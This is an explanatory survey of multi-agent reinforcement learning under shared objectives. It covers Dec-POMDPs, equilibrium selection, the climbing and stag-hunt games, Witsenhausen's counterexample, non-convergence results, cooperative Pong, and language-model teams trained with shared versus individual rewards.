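# Emergent behaviour of multi-agent systems trained on shared objectives

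## What is a shared objective, and what would it mean to predict behaviour from it?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment, where each one's actions affect the others. Researchers call each program an agent. An agent observes something, chooses an action, and changes with training. In older experiments, agents were typically small programs that learned to play simple games or move around a grid. At first they were often little more than tables of numbers, and later they were neural networks. Today an agent is often a running copy of a large language model, and its actions are pieces of text, such as commands to software or messages to other copies.

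A shared objective is a goal, written as a numerical formula, that a whole group of agents trains on. Knowing the formula narrows down what the group will do but doesn't fully determine it. Groups trained on the same formula can behave quite differently depending on what each agent sees, which agents can message each other, and which agents are in the group.

The question now has some practical importance. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how roughly 10,000 copies of an internal model, running simultaneously, proved in September 2026 that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the agents sent 2.7 million messages. Laboratories also train models directly to work together. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from February, presents an open model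 that learned through reinforcement learning when to split a job and give the parts to helpers. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) had forecast this shift from hand-written team instructions to training. By late November 2026, Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) offered a worked example of training a small swarm for about $50 of computing.

### Rewards, policies and episodes

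In reinforcement learning, an agent acts for an episode, which might be one game or one attempt at a maths problem, and receives numerical rewards. Its policy is the learned rule that turns what it has seen so far into an action, or into probabilities for the possible actions. Training means running many episodes and adjusting the policy so that whatever led to more reward becomes more likely. The training objective is the quantity this process pushes up, usually the expected total reward of an episode. Later rewards often count for a little less, in which case the total is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

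The reward shapes the policy during training. People then deploy the policy, and nothing inside it has to resemble the reward formula. So predicting behaviour from the objective means guessing what kind of policy will result from training on that objective.

Behaviour is harder to predict from the objective when a second agent is also learning. Each agent then influences the others' learning as well as the environment, as *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in setting up the problem. For example, a habit that earned reward while a partner always went left stops earning it once the partner learns to go right.

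### The common-payoff model

An objective is most clearly shared when every agent receives the same reward. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game, and *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) uses it to define the cooperative branch of the field. The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov decision process" means that what happens next depends on the current state and the current actions. "Partially observable" means that the agents do not see the whole state, and "decentralised" means that each agent acts only on its own observations.

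The model predates language models but fits them fairly well. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) use it for teams of small language models. In one task, each of four agents receives a private number from 1 to 99, written out in English. The team succeeds if any member submits the complete list in ascending order, so the agents have to share their numbers by message.

| Part of the model | In words | In the number task |
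|---|---|---|
| Agents | A finite set of decision-makers | Four copies of one language model |
| States | The full situation, including what no agent can see | Everyone's number, history, unread messages and remaining budget |
| Actions | What each agent can do at a step | Generating text, including messages and tool calls |
| Transition function | How likely each next state is, given everyone's actions | Sending fills a teammate's message queue; writing uses up budget |
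| Observations, with their probabilities | What each agent gets to see | Its own number, tool responses, notifications, the messages it opens |
| Reward function | One number for the whole team | The formula below |
| Horizon and discount | How long an episode lasts, and how much later rewards count | Finite, because each agent has a fixed allowance of tokens (word fragments) |

The reward in this task is

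$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25 \times \frac{\text{tokens the team generated}}{\text{the team's token allowance}}\right)$$

where $S$ is 1 if at least one agent gets the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds on half its allowance earns 0.875. All four agents receive that 0.875, including any that contributed nothing, and working out who actually contributed is what researchers call credit assignment. The formula has no term for who should send what to whom. Messages cost tokens, like any other text, and that is all.

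A solution to a Dec-POMDP is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent. Each local policy maps that agent's own history of actions and observations to its next action. An optimal joint policy is one with the highest expected reward. Amato notes that there is always an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, meaning that no agent chooses its actions at random. So there is at least one optimal way for the team to act, and one could imagine predicting its behaviour by computing that policy.

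In practice this mostly fails because there are too many possible policies. Take two agents, each with two possible actions and two possible observations, and let them act for three steps. Each agent can face 7 different observation histories, which gives 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies per agent and 16,384 pairs. With a fourth step, each agent has 15 histories and there are more than a billion pairs. Amato gives the general result that solving a Dec-POMDP exactly takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas the version in which one decision-maker sees everything takes only polynomial time. Training therefore settles on policies that score reasonably well, and finding out which ones requires experiment.

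### Shared rewards, individual rewards and frozen models

People use "the same objective" for at least three arrangements, and a good deal of confusion comes from moving evidence between them.

Under a shared reward, every agent receives the same number, computed from the group's result, so no agent can gain at another's expense. The number task works this way, as does *Avalon-M1* (2026), in which a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists train on one common signal. These experiments show what a group learns when its members have no conflict of interest. Any failures must come from limited information, bad luck in exploration, or errors in assigning credit to individual agents.

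Under an individual reward, every agent has the same rule but applies it to its own result. If the rule is "Fifty points for each coin you collect", two agents have conflicting interests when they reach for the same coin. Jha and colleagues also ran the number task in this form, rewarding each agent only when its own list was correct. An agent's number then helps all the other agents but not the agent itself. How agents behave when their identical goals conflict may depend far more on the situation than on the rule.

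A frozen model is one whose training is over. Researchers place copies of it in different groups and observe their behaviour, and the copies do not learn from any group's reward. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) did this with its Claude models and warned that harmless quirks in one agent might compound into unwanted results for many. This kind of test isolates the effect of grouping, but it is poor evidence about shared rewards. Bad behaviour by a team of frozen models does not count against training teams on a common score, since nobody trained that team on one.

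Real systems mix these. In *Kimi K2.5*, an orchestrator that hands out the work is trained by reinforcement learning while its helpers stay frozen. The training treats the helpers' output as an observation. The developers chose this partly because credit assignment is difficult, since whether the final answer is correct does not show which helpers did their part properly.

### Interaction structure and emergence

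The reward formula leaves out the interaction structure: who acts when, who sees what, who can message whom, who competes with whom and who directs whom. Jha and colleagues could switch off messaging in some of their teams without changing the reward, so a prediction based on the formula alone would have to be the same for teams with and without messaging.

"Emergent behaviour" is harder to define. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, applies the term broadly, to every decision of a Go program that learned by playing itself. Some philosophers instead reserve "emergent" for properties that nobody could predict from the parts or reduce to them, which would rule out forecasting before anyone ran an experiment. A more workable definition is a regular pattern in the group's behaviour that was neither in the objective nor present in one agent acting alone. Researchers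 can then investigate separately whether the pattern was predictable.

Even this version takes some care to apply. If the agents in the number task habitually announce their numbers to everyone, the reward did not specify that habit, but their prompt contains an example of such an announcement, so they did not invent it entirely on their own.

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a more formal account, written with safety in mind. They start from a global specification $\mathcal{F}^*$, which is true of a group exactly when the group does what its designer intended. Usually nobody can derive each agent's behaviour directly from $\mathcal{F}^*$, so the designer writes a local specification for each agent, $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_1, \dots, \hat{\mathcal{F}}_N$, by choosing what it observes and what earns it reward. A planning or learning method then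 produces policies that roughly meet the local specifications.

There are therefore two approximations. The first, from the whole to the parts, is specific to groups, and the second, from specification to policy, occurs in all machine learning. Altmann and colleagues locate emergence in the first, in cases where every local specification holds but $\mathcal{F}^*$ still fails.

Altmann and colleagues give the example of a small grid with two agents and five coins on a quarter circle. The pair is meant to collect all the coins in as few steps as possible. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 per coin, and the learning agents see only their own position and that of the nearest coin. The agent on the left starts equally far from a coin at the upper left and one at the lower right. If it heads for the lower right one, the other agent, which is closer, gets there first. The left agent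 turns toward the next coin, and again the other agent is nearer. This goes on until the coins run out. In the run shown in the paper, one agent collects all five coins in 20 steps while its partner trails behind and collects nothing.

Altmann and colleagues saw the same chase in agents that planned a greedy route on a full map of the grid without taking the other agent into account, so learning is not the cause. The problem appeared in both kinds of agent in 15 of 20 random layouts, which had between 2 and 12 coins. The fixes were small. For the learning agents, the researchers counted a coin as further away if the other agent stood on the path to it. The agent on the left then went up, took the top two coins and left three for its partner. Across the random layouts, the fixes saved at least four steps on average.

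This example is limited evidence for the general account, because the agents trained separately, each as if alone, and met only at test time. It shows how agents trained on individual rewards behave with an unfamiliar companion, but leaves open whether agents that trained together would have learned to split up. The account also covers only unwelcome surprises. It excludes an unplanned division of labour that suits the designer, because that behaviour would satisfy $\mathcal{F}^*$.

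One could still work out the whole chase on squared paper given the reward, the starting positions, and the fact that neither agent takes the other into account, but not from the reward alone.

### Score, strategy and new situations

Someone who knows the objective might try to forecast how well the group will score, which strategy it will use, or how it will act in situations that never came up in training. One of these forecasts can be right while another is wrong. In the coin grid, the forecast that the pair would collect all the coins was right, but the forecast that they would share the work was wrong. In a companion example with the same reward rule, two agents must cross to each other's rooms through a single doorway. They start equally far from it, arrive together and block each other until the episode times out at 30 steps, so even the forecast about the score is wrong.

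Score is the easiest of these to predict because training optimises it, but it is less informative than it looks. Grupen trained teams of pursuers to catch an evader for a shared reward, and the teams learned strategies that steered captures toward one member. The team earns the same reward whoever makes the capture, so the reward alone does not favour an even split. When Grupen forced the pursuers' policies to be symmetric, the captures evened out, but with slower pursuers, the teams without this constraint caught the evader far more often. Grupen also warns that what a group learns can vary drastically with the environment or even the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a training run, and that such changes are hard to spot in the reward. Many joint policies can earn much the same score, so the objective alone does not determine which one a team learns.

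Behaviour is even harder to predict in situations outside training, because reward shapes a policy only in situations that training episodes reach. Grupen found an example in AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself. AlphaZero played one game optimally when using look-ahead search, but its network for estimating who is winning failed to generalise to positions that were rare or absent in training.

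A group can encounter new situations in ways a single agent can't. A partner can change, a message can arrive late, or the team can grow. Jha and colleagues trained teams of four agents and then ran them with up to sixteen. In the number task, an agent's inbox on a team of four can be in 8 different states, depending on which teammates have reported so far. On a team of sixteen, it can be in 32,768 states, though the reward formula is the same.

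## Why can one objective lead to different behaviour?

Games with two agents and two or three actions each are small enough to work out by hand, and they already show much of the gap between an objective and the behaviour it produces. The main tool for analysing them is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Learning agents often settle at an equilibrium because each controls only its own policy. But a game may have several equilibria, and some may be much worse than others.

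### Several equilibria

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, trained pairs of simple learning agents on a game with two actions, say left and right. Both agents receive 10 if their choices match and 0 if they don't, so the reward gives them no reason to prefer matching on left to matching on right. An agent whose partner chooses at random earns 5 on average from either action.

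Early luck determines which side the agents settle on. If their first few matches are on the left, both agents start to favour left, so they choose it more often and match there again. Over 100 trials, the learners ended up at each equilibrium about half the time. Someone who knew only the reward could have predicted the final score exactly, but could have predicted the side no better than chance. The choice of side is a convention, and it starts to matter when agents from separate training runs meet.

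In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out that a shared-reward game can be treated as a single-agent problem whose actions are pairs of moves if a central planner chooses the moves, but not if the agents learn independently. The best achievable score is the same in the single-agent version, but when several pairs achieve that score, this version leaves out which of them each agent will play its half of.

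In the stag hunt, one equilibrium is better than the other. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. With illustrative numbers, a hunter's own reward is:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag has an expected reward of $4p$ and hunting hare gives 3, so stag is the better choice only if $p$ is above 3/4. With an untrained partner that picks at random, hunting stag has an expected reward of 2.

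Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant because it pays everyone more. They call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant because, in a symmetric game like this one, hare is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either. According to Garrido-Merchán, noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, a known case where naive prediction fails. A forecast based on the highest payoff would predict stag, but the agents would settle on hare.

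These hunters have individual rewards. If they pool the meat and each receives the total, the team earns 8 for two stag hunters, 6 for two hare hunters and 3 for one of each. The stag is now the better choice whenever $p$ is above 3/8, so a partner choosing at random is good enough. Yet both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches alone cuts the total from 6 to 3. Sharing the reward makes the good outcome easier to reach from a random start, but a pair already in the habit of hunting hare can stay there. (The stag hunt has also become a test for trained language models.)

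### Learning that stops short of the best outcome

Claus and Boutilier's best-known example is the climbing game. It has a shared reward and a single best outcome, so there is no conflict and no tie to break. Agent A chooses a column, agent B chooses a row, and both receive the number in that cell. The averages are each action's expected reward when the partner picks uniformly at random.

| | A plays a₀ | A plays a₁ | A plays a₂ | Average for B |
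|---|---|---|---|---|
| B plays b₀ | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| B plays b₁ | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| B plays b₂ | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Average for A | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

Each agent keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of what each of its own actions is worth. After playing $a$ and receiving reward $r$, it updates

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \lambda\,(r - Q(a)),$$

where the learning rate $\lambda$ sets how far one result moves the estimate. The agent then picks actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/T}$. When the "temperature" $T$ is high, the choice is almost random. As $T$ falls, the agent increasingly plays whatever has the highest estimate.

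At first, both agents sample the averages in the table. A finds a₂ best and B finds b₂ best, so they settle on that pair and earn 5. With A now playing a₂ nearly all the time, B learns from occasional experiments that b₁ earns 6, and switches. A then discovers that a₁ earns 7 against b₁ and switches too. They stay at (a₁, b₁) because any change by one agent alone lowers the reward, and moving to a₀ or b₀ alone lowers it by 37 points. If B mixed only b₀ and b₁, A would have to expect b₀ about 77% of the time before a₀ became its best choice.

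Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it as agents converging on a worse equilibrium because its actions yield higher rewards on average when paired with arbitrary actions by the partner. That average includes many actions that a trained partner would never take, but the agent has already stopped trying a₀ by the time its partner learns to avoid them.

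Claus and Boutilier found that agents did little better when they could see what their partner did. Their "joint-action learners" estimate the value of every cell in the table and track how often the partner plays each action. These agents have all the information needed to see that 11 is available, but they still choose by weighting each cell by the partner's past behaviour, which gives much the same averages. Claus and Boutilier also proved that both kinds of learner almost surely reach some equilibrium in such shared-reward games, provided that learning rates and exploration fall on a suitable schedule. The proof doesn't guarantee that they will reach the best one.

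One remedy is for agents to be optimistic, judging each action by the best result it could bring with a cooperative partner, but too much optimism causes a different failure. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, two matching pairs of actions each earn 10, mixing them up brings a penalty, and a safe pair earns 2. Purely optimistic agents did badly because both 10-point pairs looked equally good and the agents could not coordinate on one. When they also considered how likely the partner was to play the matching action, they reached an optimal pair every time.

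The problem persists with neural networks. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) tested modern methods on a repeated climbing game. The baselines earned 150 to 175 points, while an optimistic variant earned 275. These totals correspond to 25 rounds at 6, 7 and 11 points each. In *CURO*, Shi and Liu (2022) found the same problem in both main families of methods, those that estimate the value of actions and those that adjust the policy directly. They addressed it by first training agents on easier versions of the task with an altered reward, then carrying over what the agents had learned.

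Two groups can finish training on the same objective and behave differently because their earlier training differed. Designers often shape rewards by adding bonuses for reaching promising states, set so that the bonuses cancel out along the way. Garrido-Merchán reports that this shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged but can still change which one the agents learn.

### What each agent can see

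In the games so far, each agent knew everything except its partner's next move. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen constructed a problem in which the form of the best policy depends on how well one agent can observe. Lu and Li (2026) describe the problem in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* as follows.

Chance picks a starting number $x_0$ from a bell curve centred on 0, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The first controller sees $x_0$ exactly and shifts it by $u_1$, which gives $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$. The second controller sees only a blurred reading of $x_1$, with random noise of standard deviation 1 added, and subtracts $u_2$. The two share one cost, which they want to make as small as possible:

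$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[k^2 u_1^2 + (x_1 - u_2)^2\right]$$

The first term penalizes the first controller's shift, with a weight set by $k$, and the second term penalizes whatever is left at the end. The first controller has perfect information but is penalized for acting, while the second has poor information but can act without penalty.

Control engineers favour linear rules, in which the action is a fixed multiple of the observation. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) notes that these rules are optimal when the controllers see the complete state and the problem has linear dynamics, quadratic costs and bell-curve noise. Here, for example, if the second controller could see $x_1$ without noise, the first could do nothing and the second could subtract exactly $x_1$, making the cost zero.

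With the noise restored and Witsenhausen's own values, $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 0.2$, the best pair of linear rules has an average cost of 0.96. The cost is lower if the first controller moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. For example, a starting value of 3 needs a shift of 2, which adds a cost of 0.16. Noise of size 1 almost never makes 5 look like −5, so the second controller can tell which value it has received and cancel it almost perfectly. Nearly all the cost then comes from the first controller's shifts, which add about 0.40 on average.

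The first controller's push also serves as a message to the second. The problem has no message channel and the cost function has no term for signalling, but signalling reduces the total cost by more than half. If the second controller had a clear view, the same cost function would have favoured a first controller that does nothing.

It was unclear for a long time how far the result extends, but in October 2026 Lu and Li proved exactly where linear rules stop being optimal. If $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, they are optimal for any $k$. For larger $\sigma$, they are optimal only when $k$ reaches a threshold that rises towards 2 as $\sigma$ grows. At $\sigma = 5$ the threshold is about 1.98, far above the $k = 0.2$ in Witsenhausen's example. Lu and Li also showed that below the threshold, even though the objective fits on one line, no function from a very broad class, the "tame" functions, can express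 the first controller's optimal rule.

*Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (Grover and Sahai, 2010) addresses the objection that this puzzle is contrived by studying versions with bounded noise and with an adversary choosing the disturbance. In these versions too, rules that push the state to a few separate values beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. The paper also argues that the core difficulty remains if the controllers get a separate communication channel.

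Split information also makes the best policy much harder to find. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proved that finding optimal policies for a Dec-POMDP, the shared-reward model with limited observations, is complete for NEXP, the class of problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it always guessed right. This means that no polynomial-time method can solve every case, whereas the corresponding claim about the more famous class NP is still a conjecture. A single agent that sees everything can find an optimal policy in polynomial time. The problem for a single agent with a partial view falls between these two and needs only a polynomial amount of memory.

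The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team task. The puzzle asks whether one can cover an enormous square board with given types of tile when only certain types may sit side by side or one above the other. In the team task, each of two agents sees one of two randomly chosen squares on the board and names a tile for it. They incur a penalty if they name different tiles for the same square or incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares. Neither knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole board. A single agent that saw both squares could name two tiles that fit.

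Bernstein and colleagues showed that two agents are enough to make the problem this hard, even if their combined observations would reveal the complete state. The difficulty arises because the information is split between them. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024) notes that if the agents can tell each other everything, perfectly and without penalty, single-agent methods apply again. Finding a nearly optimal policy is also hard in general, as *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) points out. These results concern the worst case, and many particular team tasks are easy. But they rule out a general method for quickly computing an ideal team's behaviour from its objective.

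### Learning that never settles

Agents with individual rewards may not reach an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning rule uncoupled if an agent using it may respond to its own reward function and to what everybody is currently doing, but not to the other agents' reward functions. Most familiar learning rules in game theory are uncoupled. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* proves that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium.

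In one example, three players are arranged in a circle. Each chooses between two actions and earns 1 for choosing differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

Suppose an uncoupled learning rule always reached equilibrium, and player 1's probability were shifted slightly away from one half. This new position is the equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which only player 3's rewards have changed, so the rule must leave player 1 at rest in that game. Player 1's own rewards are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule responds to nothing else that could distinguish them, so player 1 must also stay at rest in the original game. The same argument applies to the other two players. Hart and Mas-Colell derive from this that the equilibrium is unstable, because no player corrects its own drift and some small disturbances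 therefore grow.

The argument does not apply under a shared reward, because an agent that knows its own reward function then knows everyone's. It also assumes smooth, deterministic adjustment. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, a later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, showed that random experimentation and a memory of the last two rounds are enough to reach an equilibrium without randomised policies, where one exists. Games in which agents fail to reach such an equilibrium may also be rare. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that no rule in a class of simple ones finds these equilibria in every game that has them, but that one of the rules succeeds in all but an exponentially small fraction of games with many players.

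*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) dropped the restriction on what agents may know. It proved that for some games, every deterministic, memoryless learning rule has starting points from which play doesn't converge to an equilibrium. Its main example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. The paper extended the result to approximate equilibria, with a margin of error of up to about 0.09 when rewards run from 0 to 1.

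This result is less final than it sounds. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom also worked on the earlier proof, stress that the exact theorem relies on a game with special numerical coincidences and on a demanding definition of convergence. Without those conditions, a simple rule that picks an equilibrium and moves straight to it will converge, but computing that equilibrium is believed to be intractable. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always converges faces a similar obstacle, and they explain why the usual methods of proof are unlikely to settle the question.

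Failure to converge can also come from something as mundane as step size. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, analyse a population of drivers who choose between two roads, each of which gets slower in proportion to its traffic. The drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a standard rule that shifts probability towards whichever option cost less last time. If $x_n$ is the share of drivers on the first road on day $n$, and $b$ is the share at which both roads are equally slow, then

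$$x_{n+1} = \frac{x_n}{x_n + (1 - x_n)\,e^{a(x_n - b)}}$$

The number $a$ grows with both the learning rate and the number of drivers. Traffic settles at $b$ as long as $a < 2/(b(1-b))$, which for two identical roads means $a < 8$. If 60% of drivers start on the first road and $a = 4$, the share falls to 50.1% the next day. With $a = 10$, it goes from 60% to 36%, then 70%, then 24%, because all the drivers react to the same jam at once. The share eventually alternates between roughly 86% and 14%. When the roads differ, large values of $a$ can produce chaos, in which tiny initial differences lead to very different sequences.

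Some predictions hold even then. Bielawski and colleagues note that the long-run average share of drivers on each road still equals the equilibrium share, which is 86% and 14% here. Total travel cost does not average out to its equilibrium value, because most drivers are on the crowded road on any given day. In the alternating example, the average travel cost per trip is about 50% higher than at equilibrium, which a forecaster would miss by checking only average road use.

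### What theory does predict

Theoretical predictions of score are firmest in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If each player has finitely many actions and may randomise, the game has a value, which is an average score that one player can guarantee and the other can stop them from exceeding. Suppose players A and B each show heads or tails. A wins 2 if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 1 if they differ. A can average 0.2 whatever B does by showing heads at random two-fifths of the time, and B can hold A to that average by using the same probabilities. Every equilibrium of the game gives A this average score.

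The prediction requires exactly two sides with exactly opposed rewards, both playing well. It also reveals little about how play changes from round to round. Milionis and colleagues review work in which common learning rules cycle or become chaotic in zero-sum games even while their averages converge. Other rules, such as optimistic mirror descent, do settle.

Every shared-reward game is a potential game. This means there is one function $\Phi$ such that, whenever a single agent changes its action, its own reward changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does. In a shared-reward game, $\Phi$ is the reward itself. A one-shot game in which each agent receives the team's reward minus a cost for its own action is also a potential game. If agents take turns making changes that benefit them, each change raises $\Phi$. With finitely many combinations of actions, the changes must eventually stop, and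 they can stop only at an equilibrium. In the climbing game, $\Phi$ rises from 5 to 6 to 7 and stops there, even though a reward of 11 is possible.

Agents may fail to settle if they move at the same time instead of taking turns. In the left-right game, if one agent is on the left and the other is on the right, and both switch at once, they are still mismatched, and this can repeat forever. The two-road game also has a potential, but its drivers failed to settle because they all moved together in large steps.

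Garrido-Merchán describes a counterpart for tasks with many steps, called the Markov potential game. Tasks in which all agents share a common reward qualify. If each agent independently adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its own expected reward, the group converges to an equilibrium in a number of updates that grows only polynomially. This setting assumes that the agents can see the state, which the four agents in Jha and colleagues' number task cannot.

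Garrido-Merchán also describes supermodular games, in which more effort by one agent makes effort more worthwhile for the others. If all agents start at their lowest action and repeatedly choose their best reply, they move up to the lowest equilibrium. If they start at their highest action, they move down to the highest equilibrium. Every other equilibrium lies between these two, so two runs that take little compute are enough to find the full range of possible equilibria. The stag hunt is supermodular if hunting stag counts as the higher action, and two hunters who start with the same choice will both keep to it.

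## What changes when agents are rewarded for the team's result instead of their own?

Pong is a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth, each moving a paddle up and down one side of the screen. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to play it. Each agent had its own neural network and saw the whole screen. Between experiments, the researchers changed only the rewards for a lost ball. In ordinary Pong, the player who misses loses 1 point and the opponent gains 1. In the cooperative version, both players lose 1 whoever misses. For the versions in between, the researchers kept the penalty for missing at −1 and lowered the scorer's reward, ρ, in steps from 1 to −1.

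After training, each pair played ten games, with these averages:

| Scorer's reward ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before a serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (competitive) | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 (cooperative) | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

The competitive agents often bounced the ball off the walls and served quickly, while the cooperative agents hit it straight across. In their best rallies, both cooperative paddles moved to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball along it. A random move at the edge can push a paddle in only one direction, so this position was harder to disturb.

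The long rallies under the cooperative reward are predictable, but the serving times are less so. When ρ was 0 or lower, a new rally could never earn the agents anything, so they learned not to start one. The ball went back into play only when one of the random moves built into the test launched it, which took a little over 400 frames on average. Behaviour also didn't change in proportion to the reward. Lowering ρ from 1 to 0 made rallies shorter, while lowering it from −0.5 to −0.75 increased the average rally from 6 hits to about 410. Results varied widely around these very high averages because the agents only sometimes reached the arrangement that keeps the ball going indefinitely.

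Pong can't isolate the effect of sharing a reward. The two players' rewards in the ordinary game always add up to zero, so pooling them would give the agents nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore had to invent a new goal for the cooperative version, which changed both what counted as a good result and who received the reward for it. A cleaner test changes only who receives the reward.

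### One task, two ways of paying for it

Jha and colleagues ran that test in *s3*, using the number task described earlier and a maze. The four agents have no leader, roles or turn order. Each can message one teammate or all of them, and chooses when to read the messages it receives. The agents never see each other's reasoning. They get new names in every episode, so they cannot learn a rule such as "agent 1 collects the answers".

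The shared reward is the formula given earlier, which deducts up to 0.25 from a successful team for the tokens it uses. It deducts nothing for tokens from failed teams, because otherwise a failing team could improve its score by giving up early. Jha and colleagues based the reward on the team's best result because averaging over the members would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately.

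Training then compares whole teams. Eight teams attempt each problem independently, and team $g$ with reward $R_g$ receives the "advantage"

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Suppose three teams succeed on half their token allowance and earn 0.875, while five fail. The successful teams get an advantage of about 1.3 and the others about −0.8. Training makes every token from the first three teams more likely and every token from the other five less likely, including the tokens of members who contributed nothing. Behaviour that is equally common in good and bad teams cancels out over many comparisons.

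This formula can give the small token penalty a large effect. If all eight teams succeed, and four receive rewards of 0.95 and four receive 0.93, their advantages are 1 and −1, so training responds as strongly to a difference of 0.02 as it would to the difference between success and failure. By the end of training, teams in the number task were using about 3% of their allowance.

In the individual-reward version, Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own success and kept the same token penalty. They also trained a group by imitation, teaching the model to reproduce everything that successful teams wrote.

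Each agent explores its own copy of a maze shaped like a branching tree, and all of them start in the same room. Each junction has three doors, and one of the 27 end rooms is the exit. The team wins as soon as one agent reaches it. Searching the whole tree can take 780 moves, which is usually more than a single agent can make, but any agent could find the exit alone by luck. The models first trained briefly on the maze task by imitating scripted explorers that claimed branches and reported dead ends.

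All the figures below are success rates for four agents on new problems:

| Training | Number task | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2% | 85% |
| Shared reward | 93% | 90% |
| Individual reward | 13% | 91% |
| Imitating successful teams | 35% | not run |
| Shared reward, messages off | not run | 70% |
| Trained alone, best of four | not run | 80% |

The same individual reward was close to useless in the number task but worked as well as the shared reward in the maze. Jha and colleagues attribute this difference to who benefits from a message. In the number task, an agent's number helps only its teammates. In the maze, dead-end reports help every agent that reads them find the exit, and Jha and colleagues argue that there is no conflict to discourage sharing.

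The number task supports this explanation much better than the maze does. The maze agents had already learned from the scripted explorers' demonstrations to send useful messages, and reinforcement learning added only about 5 points with either reward. They used the same two message templates throughout training. Their interests also conflicted somewhat, because the episode ended as soon as one agent got out. At most one member of each team earned anything, so an agent that helped a teammate could lose the race. The maze result therefore shows that 200 training updates on individual rewards did not destroy an existing habit of sharing. The experiments did not test whether individual rewards would have created that habit, because no individual-reward maze team started without the demonstrations. Even with the shared reward, teams that started without them solved only 14% of mazes, compared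 with 15% for the best of four agents trained alone.

### How agents learned to speak up or stay silent

The number task had no demonstrations, so the reward had a larger effect on behaviour there. Early in training, about half the shared-reward teams had a member that never sent its number, and most of the others exchanged direct messages. The agents later switched to broadcasting, at first repeating themselves. By the end, every agent in about 80% of teams broadcast exactly once.

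In the first hundred updates, few teams happened to use one broadcast each, but those that did succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams on the same problem that conversed through direct messages. Training could then reinforce the broadcasts without identifying which agent deserved credit. Over the run, the share of agents that checked their inbox before sending their own number fell from 20% to 0.4%.

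Under individual rewards, that share rose to 48%. Late in training, 85% of teams had at least one agent that sent nothing, and 39% had at least two. Agents that never sent a message were right 5.6% of the time at this stage, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent at least one. If three agents share their numbers and the fourth does not, only the fourth can assemble the full list. Yet teams with a silent member succeeded about 6 points less often than other teams on the same problem. The task is therefore a social dilemma, and the agents behaved as game theory predicts.

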